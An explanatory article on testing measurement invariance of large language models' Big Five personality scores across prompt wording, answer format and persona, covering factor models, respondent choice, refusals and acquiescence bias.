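# Measurement invariance testing of LLM personality scores across wording, answer format and persona

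## What measurement invariance means for an LLM's personality score

A test or questionnaire has measurement invariance across a set of groups or conditions when respondents with the same amount of the measured quality give answers with the same distribution, whichever group or condition they are in. Psychologists developed the idea to check whether a test works the same way for different groups, such as men and women or people in different countries. It recently became useful for large language models (LLMs) too, because researchers now give them human personality questionnaires and publish the scores. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) alone covers 50 LLMs and 45 questionnaires.

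*FATE-5* (2026), a paper on controlling the personality that an LLM expresses, lists prompt wording and response format among the things that shift a model's personality scores. So if one model scores 3.5 on extraversion and another scores 3.75, or the same model gets both scores under two prompts, a reader cannot yet tell whether the difference comes from the models or from how the questions work.

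### The Big Five and how an LLM gets a score

The Big Five are broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe how people differ: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is a latent trait, which researchers can't observe directly and instead estimate from questionnaire answers. Several questionnaires of different lengths measure these traits. The IPIP Big Five Markers have 50 items, the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) has 60 and the IPIP-NEO-300 has 300.

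An item is a single statement, which the respondent usually rates on an ordered (Likert) scale, for instance from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Agreement can indicate more or less of a trait, depending on the item. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give two neuroticism items as examples. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing indicates more neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing indicates less. Before averaging the answers, the scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6. A model that answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second therefore gets 4 on both, for a neuroticism score of 4.

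Giving such a questionnaire to an LLM requires choices that a paper form does not. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, print the prompt they gave to a 2023 version of GPT-4. It contains, in order, an instruction to reply with a single letter, the BFI-2's own instruction to rate agreement, the stem "I am someone who", an item such as "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", and five lettered options from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly". They asked the items in the printed order, kept all earlier questions and answers in the context, and repeated the whole questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of 1.0, at which the model picks its words partly at random. Meyer and colleagues instead asked each item in a fresh context, so that no earlier answer could influence it, and set the temperature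 to zero, which removes the randomness of sampling.

Studies also differ in how they handle items that a model declines to answer. Sühr and Dorner's team scored a refusal as "Neutral; no opinion". *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) leaves an item blank if the model still gives no usable answer after a fixed number of retries. Scoring refusals as neutral pulls the average toward 3, so a prompt that provokes more refusals will make the model's personality look more moderate.

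### A model of a single answer

To separate the trait from the workings of the item, psychometricians write down how an answer comes about. The simplest version is the one-factor model:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the scored answer to one item and η (eta) is the respondent's level on the latent trait. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when the trait is at zero. The residual ε (epsilon) is the remainder, which combines random fluctuation with anything specific to that item. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, explain the model as an ordinary regression line with slope λ. Unlike the predictor in an ordinary regression, η is not measured directly.

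The trait has no natural unit or zero point, so the analyst chooses them, often by setting the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An extraversion score of 0 then means average extraversion in that sample. If an item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5, a respondent one unit above average has an expected answer of 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The straight line is a convenient approximation, since real answers are whole numbers from 1 to 5.

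The "inventive" item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, the BFI-2's name for openness, among 470 people, but only 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Both loadings come from principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. With answers and trait both in standard units, the squared loading is the share of variation in the answers that goes with the trait, which is 36% for the people and about 6% for the model. Sühr and Dorner's team conclude that the item cannot measure an LLM's personality. But the model's loading may be low because its trait level hardly varied when it answered the same prompt 100 times, and a trait that does not vary cannot explain variation in the answers. Of the 60 items, 18 drew the same answer every time and had to be left out.

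Researchers can fit this model to an LLM's answers without assuming that the LLM has a personality. Wu and colleagues distinguish the latent variable, a statistical quantity estimated from item responses, from the construct, the theoretical idea of extraversion and its links to other ideas. Invariance concerns the latent variable, while claims about the construct need evidence from outside the questionnaire.

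### The formal definition

The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. A set of answers X is measurement invariant with respect to a variable V if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all possible values of the three quantities. F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of answers at or below x. The letter w stands for the trait level (η in the one-factor model) and v for the group or condition. The vertical bar means "given". In words: for anyone who already knows the respondent's trait level, learning the condition does nothing to improve a prediction of the answers. Meredith proves that this is the same as requiring X and V to be statistically independent among respondents at any one trait level.

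The definition allows the groups to differ in the trait itself, by any amount, because it compares only respondents at the same level of the trait. It also covers the whole distribution of answers, so equal averages are not enough. In Meredith's hiring example, if scores scatter more widely in one group than in another, two equally qualified applicants have different chances of passing the cutoff, even though the test is right on average for both groups. Full invariance in the one-factor model therefore requires the loadings, intercepts and residual variances all to match, and researchers test these as successive levels.

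### Why a shifted score is not yet a finding

Suppose a model takes the same ten-item scale under prompt A and again under prompt B, and its score goes up. Averaging the one-factor model over the items (shown by a bar) and subtracting gives

score B − score A = (τ̄B − τ̄A) + (λ̄BηB − λ̄AηA) + (ε̄B − ε̄A)

A model's score may differ between prompts A and B because the trait itself changed, so that ηB differs from ηA. The answers may also be noisy, with residuals that happened to be higher the second time, or the items may work differently under the new prompt, with other intercepts or loadings. A table of scores shows only the combined effect of these changes. Hirschfeld and von Brachel note in *Multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis* that, for human groups, a difference in means can come from either the construct or its link to the score unless that link is stable.

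A constructed example shows how a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in the trait. Suppose a scale has ten items, each with an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5 after reverse-keyed answers are flipped, and the model's trait level is 1. The expected answer to each item is then 3.5, and so is the expected scale mean. If rewording makes five of the items easier to agree with, raising their intercepts by 0.5, the expected scale mean rises by (5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.25 even though the trait level is unchanged.

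| What changed | Items 1–5 | Items 6–10 | Scale mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original wording) | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Five intercepts rise by 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| The trait rises by 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| All ten intercepts rise by 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Anyone who saw only the last column would report that the model had become more extraverted in all three altered cases. The item columns help show whether the trait changed, because a change in the trait raises every item's score in proportion to its loading. The rewording raised half of the scores and left the others unchanged. Psychometricians call such a difference in a single item differential item functioning (DIF).

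Noise could also have produced the 0.25. If each residual is an independent random draw with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two single runs of a ten-item scale has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a gap of 0.25 could easily arise by chance. With 100 runs under each prompt, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.045, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. More runs would make it more certain that the score had risen, but they would not show whether the trait had risen too.

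The bottom two rows of the table are identical because shifting all the intercepts in proportion to the loadings produces the same expected answers as a change of trait. The answers alone therefore can't distinguish the two. To test for changed intercepts, an analyst must assume that some items, the anchor items, kept theirs.

Changed items also distort what an individual answer means. Ignoring the residual, one can estimate the trait from an item score as (x − τ) / λ. Wu and colleagues do so for an imaginary mathematics item given to American and Japanese students. With a loading of 1 in both countries but intercepts of 2 and 4, the same item score of 5 means a trait level of 3 for the American and 1 for the Japanese student. If the intercepts are both 0 but the loadings are 1 and 0.5, an item score of 2 means a trait level of 2 in one country and 4 in the other, and the gap widens as scores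 go up. A researcher could correct an intercept shift by subtracting a constant, but this would not work for a changed loading, because the size of the error then depends on the respondent's trait level.

A steady score alone is therefore weak evidence of invariance. If the rewording had raised five intercepts by 0.5 and lowered the other five by the same amount, the scale mean would have stayed at 3.5 even though every item had changed. Conversely, a score can change while invariance holds. If a prompt tells the model to answer as a lively and sociable person, and its extraversion score rises because η is higher while the loadings and intercepts stay the same, the questionnaire is working as it should.

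### From groups of people to prompts

The definition of measurement invariance is not limited to comparisons between groups of people, although these dominate the literature. Meredith's paper opens with one such comparison, the scores of 86 women and 71 men on twelve cognitive tests. He expected the grouping variable V to stand for attributes such as sex, age or ethnicity, but added that its precise nature "is immaterial". Wu and colleagues say their advice also applies to groupings defined by interventions, and to the same respondents at different times.

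Psychologists have also used the method on experiments that varied only how a test was presented. Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen (2005), in *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance*, studied whether reminding people of a stereotype about their group lowers their scores. In one of their three experiments, 295 Dutch secondary school students took the same three short ability tests from one of two booklets. One booklet called each part an intelligence test and asked about ethnic background beforehand. The other didn't mention intelligence and asked about background afterwards. Because the booklets were handed out at random, the two groups should have had the same ability on average, and a difference in intercepts would point to the presentation. From the three experiments together, Wicherts and colleagues concluded that stereotype threat does bias the measurement of intelligence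 and mathematical ability.

A prompt is to an LLM roughly what the booklet was to those students. The comparison is cleaner in one respect, because the same model can take both versions in separate contexts, with no memory of the other. But it is hard to tell whether changing the prompt also changed the trait. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) addresses this in its design. It uses five personas (descriptions of who the model should answer as) and treats the choice of persona as the only part of the prompt that should affect the score. It also varies the phrasing of the persona, the task instruction and the wording of the items, while preserving their meaning. If rephrasing really leaves the trait unchanged, any systematic difference in the answers between phrasings is a failure of invariance. Meredith excluded this case "to avoid trivialities", assuming throughout that trait and group are related.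 This simplification isn't available when the persona changes, because a persona is supposed to change the trait.

Invariance in one comparison does not guarantee invariance in another. Meredith warns that a test can be invariant between the sexes but fail once the researcher divides each sex by age. Similarly, a questionnaire that is invariant across wordings may not be invariant across answer formats. Evidence that the BFI-2 works differently in people and in GPT-4 also does not show whether it works the same way under two prompts given to GPT-4.

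In practice, the question is thus always whether two particular scores can be compared, given that they come from different prompts, answer formats or models. When only the prompt differs, the answers are still on the same scale. This may not hold when the format changes, because a rating from 1 to 5 and a choice between two statements are different variables, and the scores then have to be compared through an estimate of the trait. Scores from two models may not be comparable even when the prompts are identical. Sühr and Dorner's team argue that invariance between LLMs can't be taken for granted, since developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. Their example is MMLU, a knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, where extra training in law would raise a model's average without making it any more intelligent. The same objection applies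 to personality questionnaires. If one developer has trained its model to deny having feelings, the model may give low ratings to items about worry and sadness for that reason alone. Its neuroticism score would then be lower than another model's even if the two answered every other item on the scale identically.

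## Choosing the respondents and the conditions to compare

To find out whether an item's loading changes under a new prompt, an analyst first has to estimate the loading, and that takes respondents who differ on the trait. In the one-factor model, two items vary together only because both follow the trait. Their covariance is

cov(x₁, x₂) = λ₁λ₂ψ

where ψ (psi) is the variance of the trait across respondents. If all respondents have the same trait level, ψ is zero and so is the covariance, whatever the loadings are.

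One model at temperature zero is in this position because it gives nearly the same answers every time. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that repeated calls can still differ because of floating-point arithmetic and unannounced provider updates, but these differences have nothing to do with extraversion. Raising the temperature may not help much. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave the BFI-2 to mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without a persona, and most items showed no variation at temperatures of 0, 0.5 or even 1. The later experiment with 100 GPT-4 runs produced some variation, so researchers have to check how much a given setup produces.

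### Individual or population

Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers fluctuate, or whether its probability distribution over answers is a population, with each reply sampling one member. They found that earlier studies disagreed, and they analysed their own data both ways. There may be no general answer, but a researcher can choose between the two for a particular study based on what its conclusion will be about. If the conclusion is about differences between models, the models have to be the respondents.

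| Source of variation | One respondent | What the loadings describe | What the data can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models | A model | How models differ from each other | Comparing models across prompts |
| Many personas given to one model | The model with one persona | How the model's answers differ between characters | Comparing that model's characters across prompts |
| Repeated sampling | One run | Random variation around one profile | Estimating the precision of that model's average score |

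These loadings may differ. A model may play shy and sociable characters so consistently that the extraversion items correlate strongly across its personas. Across models without personas, the same items might mostly reflect how readily each developer's model agrees with flattering statements. A questionnaire that measures extraversion well across personas could therefore still fail to rank the models on it.

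Repeated sampling is the easiest way to get variation and also the easiest to misuse. In the review article *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow. Repeated runs are better used to estimate each respondent's answers more precisely. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the 95% confidence interval of the mean is within, say, 0.2 points either way. Studies of individual items need many more runs than studies of scale scores. If each answer has an independent random component with a standard deviation of 1, a single item needs nearly 100 runs to reach the 0.2-point precision, but the mean of a ten-item scale needs only about 10.

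### Building 1,250 respondents from one model

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, used personas to create a population within each of 18 models. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. The models came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The newest was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the findings describe models now more than two years old.

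Each prompt began with a fixed instruction to answer in a way that matched a description. The description was one of 50 short biographies from PersonaChat, a dialogue dataset, with details such as a favourite food or a parent's job. The prompt then gave an item instruction, such as "Thinking about the statement", the item itself, and an item postamble, which asked for a rating and listed the options. Each questionnaire had five item instructions and five postambles, which differed only in phrasing. For example, one postamble asked the model to rate "how much you agree" and another "how much you agree or disagree". Combining the biographies, item instructions and postambles gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

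Every simulated respondent answered 419 items, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. Of these items, 300 came from the IPIP-NEO and 44 from the Big Five Inventory (BFI), the predecessor of the BFI-2. The rest came from 11 scales measuring related things such as aggression, creativity and mood. The researchers asked each item separately and recorded the most probable of the permitted answers, so differences between respondents came from the prompts and not from random sampling. Because they used the same 1,250 combinations for every questionnaire, they could correlate a respondent's score on one with its score on another.

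They measured reliability partly with Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how far the items of a scale vary together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. When items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. Serapio-García and colleagues required alpha and two related coefficients to be at least 0.70. On the IPIP-NEO, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67. The same model, further trained to follow instructions, reached 0.84 to 0.96, and GPT-4o reached 0.95 to 0.97.

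Validity followed a similar pattern. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, IPIP-NEO scores correlated at 0.90 on average with BFI scores for the same trait. In the three Llama 2 models without instruction training, the average was about zero. The researchers also wanted these correlations to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The difference was 0.51 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.48 for GPT-4o. It was only 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although that model's scores on the two questionnaires agreed well (0.84). In the better models, scores also correlated with other scales as expected. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with its scores for valuing achievement.

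These results show that a model can keep a character consistent across two questionnaires and several phrasings. They do not establish measurement invariance, because alpha can be high even when the factor structure is wrong. When Llama 2 answered the BFI-2 as 100 personas in a shared context, Sühr and colleagues found an average alpha of 0.94, but a factor model with one factor per trait had a comparative fit index of 0.49, where 0.95 or more is acceptable. This simple factor model also fit human answers (0.79) and GPT-4's answers (0.78) poorly. A more detailed one, with three subscales per trait and a factor for general agreement, came close to acceptable fit for human answers, but its estimation did not converge for the LLMs under any setup.

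Serapio-García and colleagues considered their data unsuitable for conventional factor analysis because they had reused the same personas with different instructions instead of sampling new individuals. They still ran an exploratory analysis, "with great caution". In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, over 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the expected factor, compared with under 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

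Their worry about duplicates is easy to quantify. Each biography appears 25 times, so the 1,250 rows contain far less information than 1,250 separate characters would. For estimating an average, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of rows per biography and ρ is the share of the score variance that lies between biographies. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,250 rows are worth about 96 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.8, about 62. Even the 50 biographies overlap. One set of five sentences about a pizza lover called Tom occurs twice in the list in different orders, and two biographies describe the same widow who wants to be a famous photographer.

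For an invariance test, it makes more sense to treat the 50 biographies as respondents and the 25 combinations of instruction and postamble as conditions. The test has to separate differences between characters from differences between prompts, and putting all 1,250 rows into one analysis mixes the two. The researchers have published their data, so others could rearrange them this way, although 50 respondents are few for scales of 60 items each.

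### When prompts do not add respondents

A study of reading tests shows that a new prompt can add little. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict item discrimination, the correlation between answering an item correctly and the total test score. Discrimination in an ability test is much like a loading in a personality questionnaire. They had discrimination values from human test-takers for 793 Cambridge reading items. Each of 42 LLMs answered the items four times, once without a role and once each as a weak, an average and a good student of English. This gave 168 simulated respondents, and the researchers used their answers to calculate a discrimination value for each item.

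With all 168 respondents, these values correlated at 0.231 with the human values, counting only comparisons between items at the same level of difficulty for learners. Keeping one randomly chosen prompt per model gave an average correlation of 0.211, so quadrupling the number of respondents by using all four prompts hardly improved the result. When the respondents were only the four prompts of a single model, the average correlation was −0.006.

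That last figure is partly due to the small pool. Correlations based on four respondents are very noisy, and Chen and colleagues set the correlation to zero whenever all four agreed on an item. A fairer comparison would use four different models. But the prompts also failed to create students of different ability. Accuracy rose in the intended order in only 8 of the 42 models, and the "good" students beat the "weak" ones by an average of 0.56 percentage points. Personality prompts can have much larger effects, so the reading study doesn't show that personas never work. It does give a reason to check that personas differ on the trait before counting them as respondents.

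### Respondents who are not independent

Standard multi-group factor analysis assumes that the groups contain different, unrelated respondents. If the same 50 biographies are used under prompts A and B, the data are repeated measures. A character who loves parties will tend to agree with an item about parties under both prompts, more than its extraversion would predict, so the item's residuals are correlated across conditions. A repeated-measures factor model allows for these correlations.

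Ignoring the pairing can hide a real difference. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 under each prompt and correlate at 0.8 between prompts. With 50 respondents, the standard error of the average difference is √(2 × 0.6² × (1 − 0.8) / 50) ≈ 0.05. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated drops the factor (1 − 0.8) and raises the standard error to 0.12. A shift of 0.15 is then little more than one standard error instead of nearly three, so it would not be statistically significant.

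Models from the same family are not independent either. They often share training data, architecture and fine-tuning methods, and a chat model may be a further-trained copy of a base model in the same sample. In the reading study, 16 of the 42 models were Qwen models. When Chen and colleagues gave six family groups equal weight, the correlation with human discrimination was 0.189, compared with 0.204 for random pools of the same size. Leaving out one family at a time gave correlations between 0.169 and 0.253, so no single family produced the correlation, but its size depended on which models were included.

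Lin recommends reporting the number of clusters and how similar the members of each cluster are, and using cluster averages, multilevel models or standard errors that allow for clustering. With only six families as clusters, the usual clustered standard errors are unreliable. A simple additional check is to repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time.

### How many respondents a factor model needs

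A one-factor model for the 12 BFI-2 items that measure a single trait has 36 parameters to estimate per condition: 12 loadings, 12 intercepts and 12 residual variances. A five-factor model for all 60 items has 190, including the correlations between traits. A common rule of thumb for human samples is at least 200 respondents per group, though strong loadings can reduce the number needed and weak ones can increase it.

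Factor models work from correlations, which are imprecise in small samples. Two items with standardised loadings of 0.6 should correlate at 0.36. With 50 respondents, the 95% range for the observed correlation is roughly 0.12 to 0.60, and with 400 it narrows to about 0.27 to 0.45. When a questionnaire has more items than there are respondents, the covariance matrix is also singular, and the usual maximum-likelihood test of fit cannot be computed. Published panels of 50 or 56 models are therefore too small for a 60-item analysis, though they may be enough to look for large changes in one short scale at a time.

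Personas make it practical to have 200 respondents, provided that the 200 descriptions differ in content and aren't just 20 descriptions phrased ten ways. The descriptions also have to vary the trait without repeating the items. If a persona is "very talkative" and the item is "is talkative", a high rating may show only that the model can match the words. A biography about something unrelated to the trait, such as pizza, avoids this problem but may produce little variation in extraversion. A pilot run can show whether the descriptions spread the scores enough.

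### Crossing wording, format and persona

Lin requires invariance tests for comparisons between humans and LLMs, and between models when the claim concerns the trait itself, but mostly treats differences between prompt variants as a matter of reliability. Checking whether scores stay the same across prompts is enough if the goal is only a stable number, but interpreting a changed score as a changed trait requires knowing whether the items still measure the trait in the same way.

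A crossed design includes every combination of the features under study. The grid below crosses two wordings, two answer formats and two persona framings, for eight conditions. The respondents are biographies given to one model. In half of the conditions, every biography has the same sentence added, saying that the person is at a job interview.

| Wording | Persona framing | Rating from 1 to 5 | Choice between two statements |
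|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Biography only | A | B |
| Original | Biography and job interview | C | D |
| Paraphrase | Biography only | E | F |
| Paraphrase | Biography and job interview | G | H |

Comparing A with E isolates the effect of wording, A with B the effect of format, and A with C the effect of persona framing. Comparing A with H would mix all three. The grid can also reveal interactions. If paraphrasing raises the score by 0.25 from A to E but does not change it from C to G, the effect of wording depends on the persona framing. A study that varied only the wording would miss this.

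With 200 biographies and 60 questions in each format, the grid requires 96,000 answers per run, or 960,000 for ten runs. Serapio-García and colleagues collected more than half that number from each model. If the budget is smaller, it is better to cut conditions than respondents, because 20 respondents per condition are too few to fit a factor model.

### What counts as a paraphrase

A wording test is only informative if the new item means the same as the old one, measures the same trait and has the same keying. "Things worry me" is a fair substitute for "I worry about things", but "I am rarely worried" turns a forward-keyed item into a reverse-keyed one. Reverse scoring restores the direction of the trait, but any tendency to agree with everything now lowers the score instead of raising it. The new item must also be as strong as the old one. Fewer people would agree that they "worry constantly",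 so a lower average answer to that item would be correct and not a sign of bias.

People should check that reworded items keep their meaning before any model answers them. Lin calls for experts to review whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning and tone, followed by a test of whether the two versions work equivalently in practice. For the review, researchers can show raters the items without any model results and ask which trait each one measures, in which direction and how strongly. If researchers choose paraphrases after seeing the models' answers, they can create invariance by keeping only the ones that agree with the original. The most convincing check is to give both versions to a human sample, because a difference that also appears in people probably comes from a change in meaning.

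A paraphrase can also expose a problem with the original. Published questionnaires are likely to be in the training data, and Lin suggests that systematic differences between equivalent versions may show that a model is retrieving familiar text. The original wording is therefore a reference point, but not necessarily the more accurate version.

### Context and refusals

Asking every item in a fresh context is the safer default. In a shared context, items can correlate because the model is continuing a consistent text, which violates the factor model's usual assumption that residuals are independent. Sühr and colleagues compared both methods using personas, and average alpha was higher in the shared context for all three models: 0.94 against 0.85 for Llama 2, 0.72 against 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.92 against 0.90 for GPT-4. A shared context also makes it hard to trace a difference to one item,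 because rewording one question can alter every later answer. Researchers who want to study a questionnaire as a single conversation should at least keep the item order the same in all conditions.

Refusals are missing data. Scoring them as neutral pulls the average toward 3, which can look like a difference between conditions. For example, if a model's answers average 4 under both prompts but it refuses a quarter of the items under prompt B, its score under B drops to 3.75. Serapio-García and colleagues allowed the models to produce only the listed options, which prevents missing answers but also hides which items a model would have declined.

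It is better to leave the answer blank and report refusal rates for each item and condition. Factor-analysis software can estimate the model from the remaining answers, assuming that the observed answers explain which ones are missing. This assumption often looks doubtful for LLMs, which may refuse precisely the items about feelings. A rough check is to score all refusals as 1 and then as 5. In the example, the average under prompt B could lie between 3.25 and 4.25, so the data cannot show whether prompt B raised or lowered the score.

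## Checking first for agreement that ignores what the item says

Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". If a respondent agrees with both, something other than neuroticism has influenced the answers. In people, psychologists call this acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It is one kind of response bias, which also includes tendencies to disagree or to choose an option with a particular label. Checking for acquiescence takes only two averages per respondent, so it makes sense to do it before fitting a factor model.

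### Two averages that separate trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues write a raw answer, before any reverse scoring, as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait θ (theta) corresponds to η in the one-factor model but is measured in points on the answer scale. The response bias b is positive for a respondent that leans toward agreeing and negative for one that leans toward disagreeing, and ε is noise.

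With enough items for the noise to cancel, the forward-keyed items have a mean of F = θ + b and the reverse-keyed items a mean of R = 2m − θ + b. Bias pushes both means the same way, while the trait pushes them in opposite directions. Half the difference therefore gives the trait, and half the sum gives the bias:

θ̂ = m + (F − R)/2

b̂ = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its estimated trait is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.2, which would make the model look very extraverted. A researcher who used only the reverse-keyed items, subtracting each answer from 6 as usual, would report 2.6, which would make it look slightly introverted.

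An ordinary questionnaire score falls in between. Its expected value is θ + (1 − 2p)b, where p is the share of reverse-keyed items. With two reverse-keyed items out of ten, this model would score 3.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 3.88. With five out of ten, the bias cancels and the score is 3.4, which is why balanced keying can correct a score. Meyer and colleagues use the term "response orthogonality" for the proportion of items on which trait and bias point in opposite directions.

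A change in bias between two prompts is also a failure of measurement invariance. If a new prompt raises b by 0.5, respondents at the same trait level score 0.5 higher on the forward-keyed items and, after reverse scoring, 0.5 lower on the reverse-keyed items. In the one-factor model, the intercepts move in opposite directions while the loadings stay the same. An analyst can spot this by computing b̂ under each prompt. If every item is forward-keyed, all the intercepts rise together, which looks the same as a higher trait level.

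The estimate needs a reasonable number of items. If each answer has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, b̂ has a standard error of 0.32 on a scale with five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items. On the neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO-300, which has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, it is 0.13. Repeating the prompt reduces the sampling noise but not the effect of peculiarities in individual items. The response model also has no term for how easy an item is to agree with, so an unbiased respondent will get a positive b̂ if the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are both mild statements. It is therefore safer to compare b̂ not with zero but with its value for people who took the same questionnaire, or for the same model under another prompt.

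### Differences between models and between people

With many respondents, the correlation between F and R shows whether they differ more in trait or in bias. If trait and bias are independent across respondents, with variances σ²_θ and σ²_b, then

cov(F, R) = σ²_b − σ²_θ

When noise is negligible, both means have the variance σ²_θ + σ²_b. Dividing by it gives the correlation ρ (rho), and rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

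σ²_b / (σ²_θ + σ²_b) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means respondents differ only in trait, 0 means trait and bias contribute equally to their differences, and +1 means they differ only in bias.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 instruction-tuned models. They gave the models no persona and counted each one as a single respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models available in spring 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They compared the models' answers to the IPIP-NEO-300 with an existing dataset of answers from 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the questionnaire's items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

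| Trait | All 56 models | Without 5 models that always gave the same answer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

*Correlation between the average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items*

People who agreed more with the forward-keyed items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, as they should, but models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other. The formula gives a bias share of 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for the people. Noise cannot explain this difference, because it pulls every correlation toward zero and both shares toward 50%.

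Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Their forward–reverse correlations were also weaker than those of the open-weight models, though still well outside the human range. Meyer and colleagues treat those correlations as descriptive because there were only ten proprietary models.

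Across all the instruments that had both kinds of item, the average absolute bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average human. The human figure understates individual people's bias because it comes from answers averaged over the whole sample, where yea-sayers and nay-sayers cancel each other out.

### How bias produces an excellent alpha

The study also included 24 measures of risk preference, which 1,507 people had taken earlier. Some were rating scales and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. A lottery task can be reverse-keyed too, if the risky option is B in some problems and A in others. A respondent that always picks B then shows a bias toward a label and no consistent attitude to risk.

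Across all 29 instruments (these 24 and the five Big Five scales), the share of reverse-keyed items strongly predicted the average correlation between items in the models' answers (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the items hardly correlated, and alpha fell as low as −0.52.

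Alpha rises when items vary together, whatever the cause. Take ten items, each with a noise variance of 0.5, and a group of models that differ in bias with a variance of 0.5 but not at all in the trait. If all ten items are forward-keyed, any two of them correlate at 0.5, because a model that leans toward agreeing gives higher answers to both. The ten item variances sum to 10 and the total score has a variance of 55, so

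α = 10/9 × (1 − 10/55) = 0.91

If five of the ten items are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels in the total score, and the total score's variance drops to 5. Alpha becomes 10/9 × (1 − 10/5) = −1.11. The models are equally biased in both cases, and the trait does not vary in either.

The relationship between keying and consistency held in all ten prompting conditions that Meyer and colleagues tried on the open-weight models, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. The conditions differed in whether earlier items stayed in the context, whether the researchers read the answer from the generated text or from next-token probabilities, and whether the options appeared in the usual or reversed order. Some included a real person's previous answers in the context.

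A high alpha does not always come from response bias. The keying of the IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced, so response bias would have lowered the alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found for GPT-4o. Those alphas were high, so the consistency must have another source, presumably the personas. Response bias seems a more likely explanation for the untuned PaLM model's negative alphas.

### What a variance share leaves open

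Meyer and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the apparent profiles are "not properties of the models themselves". The variance shares alone do not establish this, because they describe how models differ from each other. Suppose that all 56 models had an extraversion of 3.8 under every prompt and with every set of items, but differed in bias. The trait variance would be zero and the bias share 100%, even though each model had a stable trait level.

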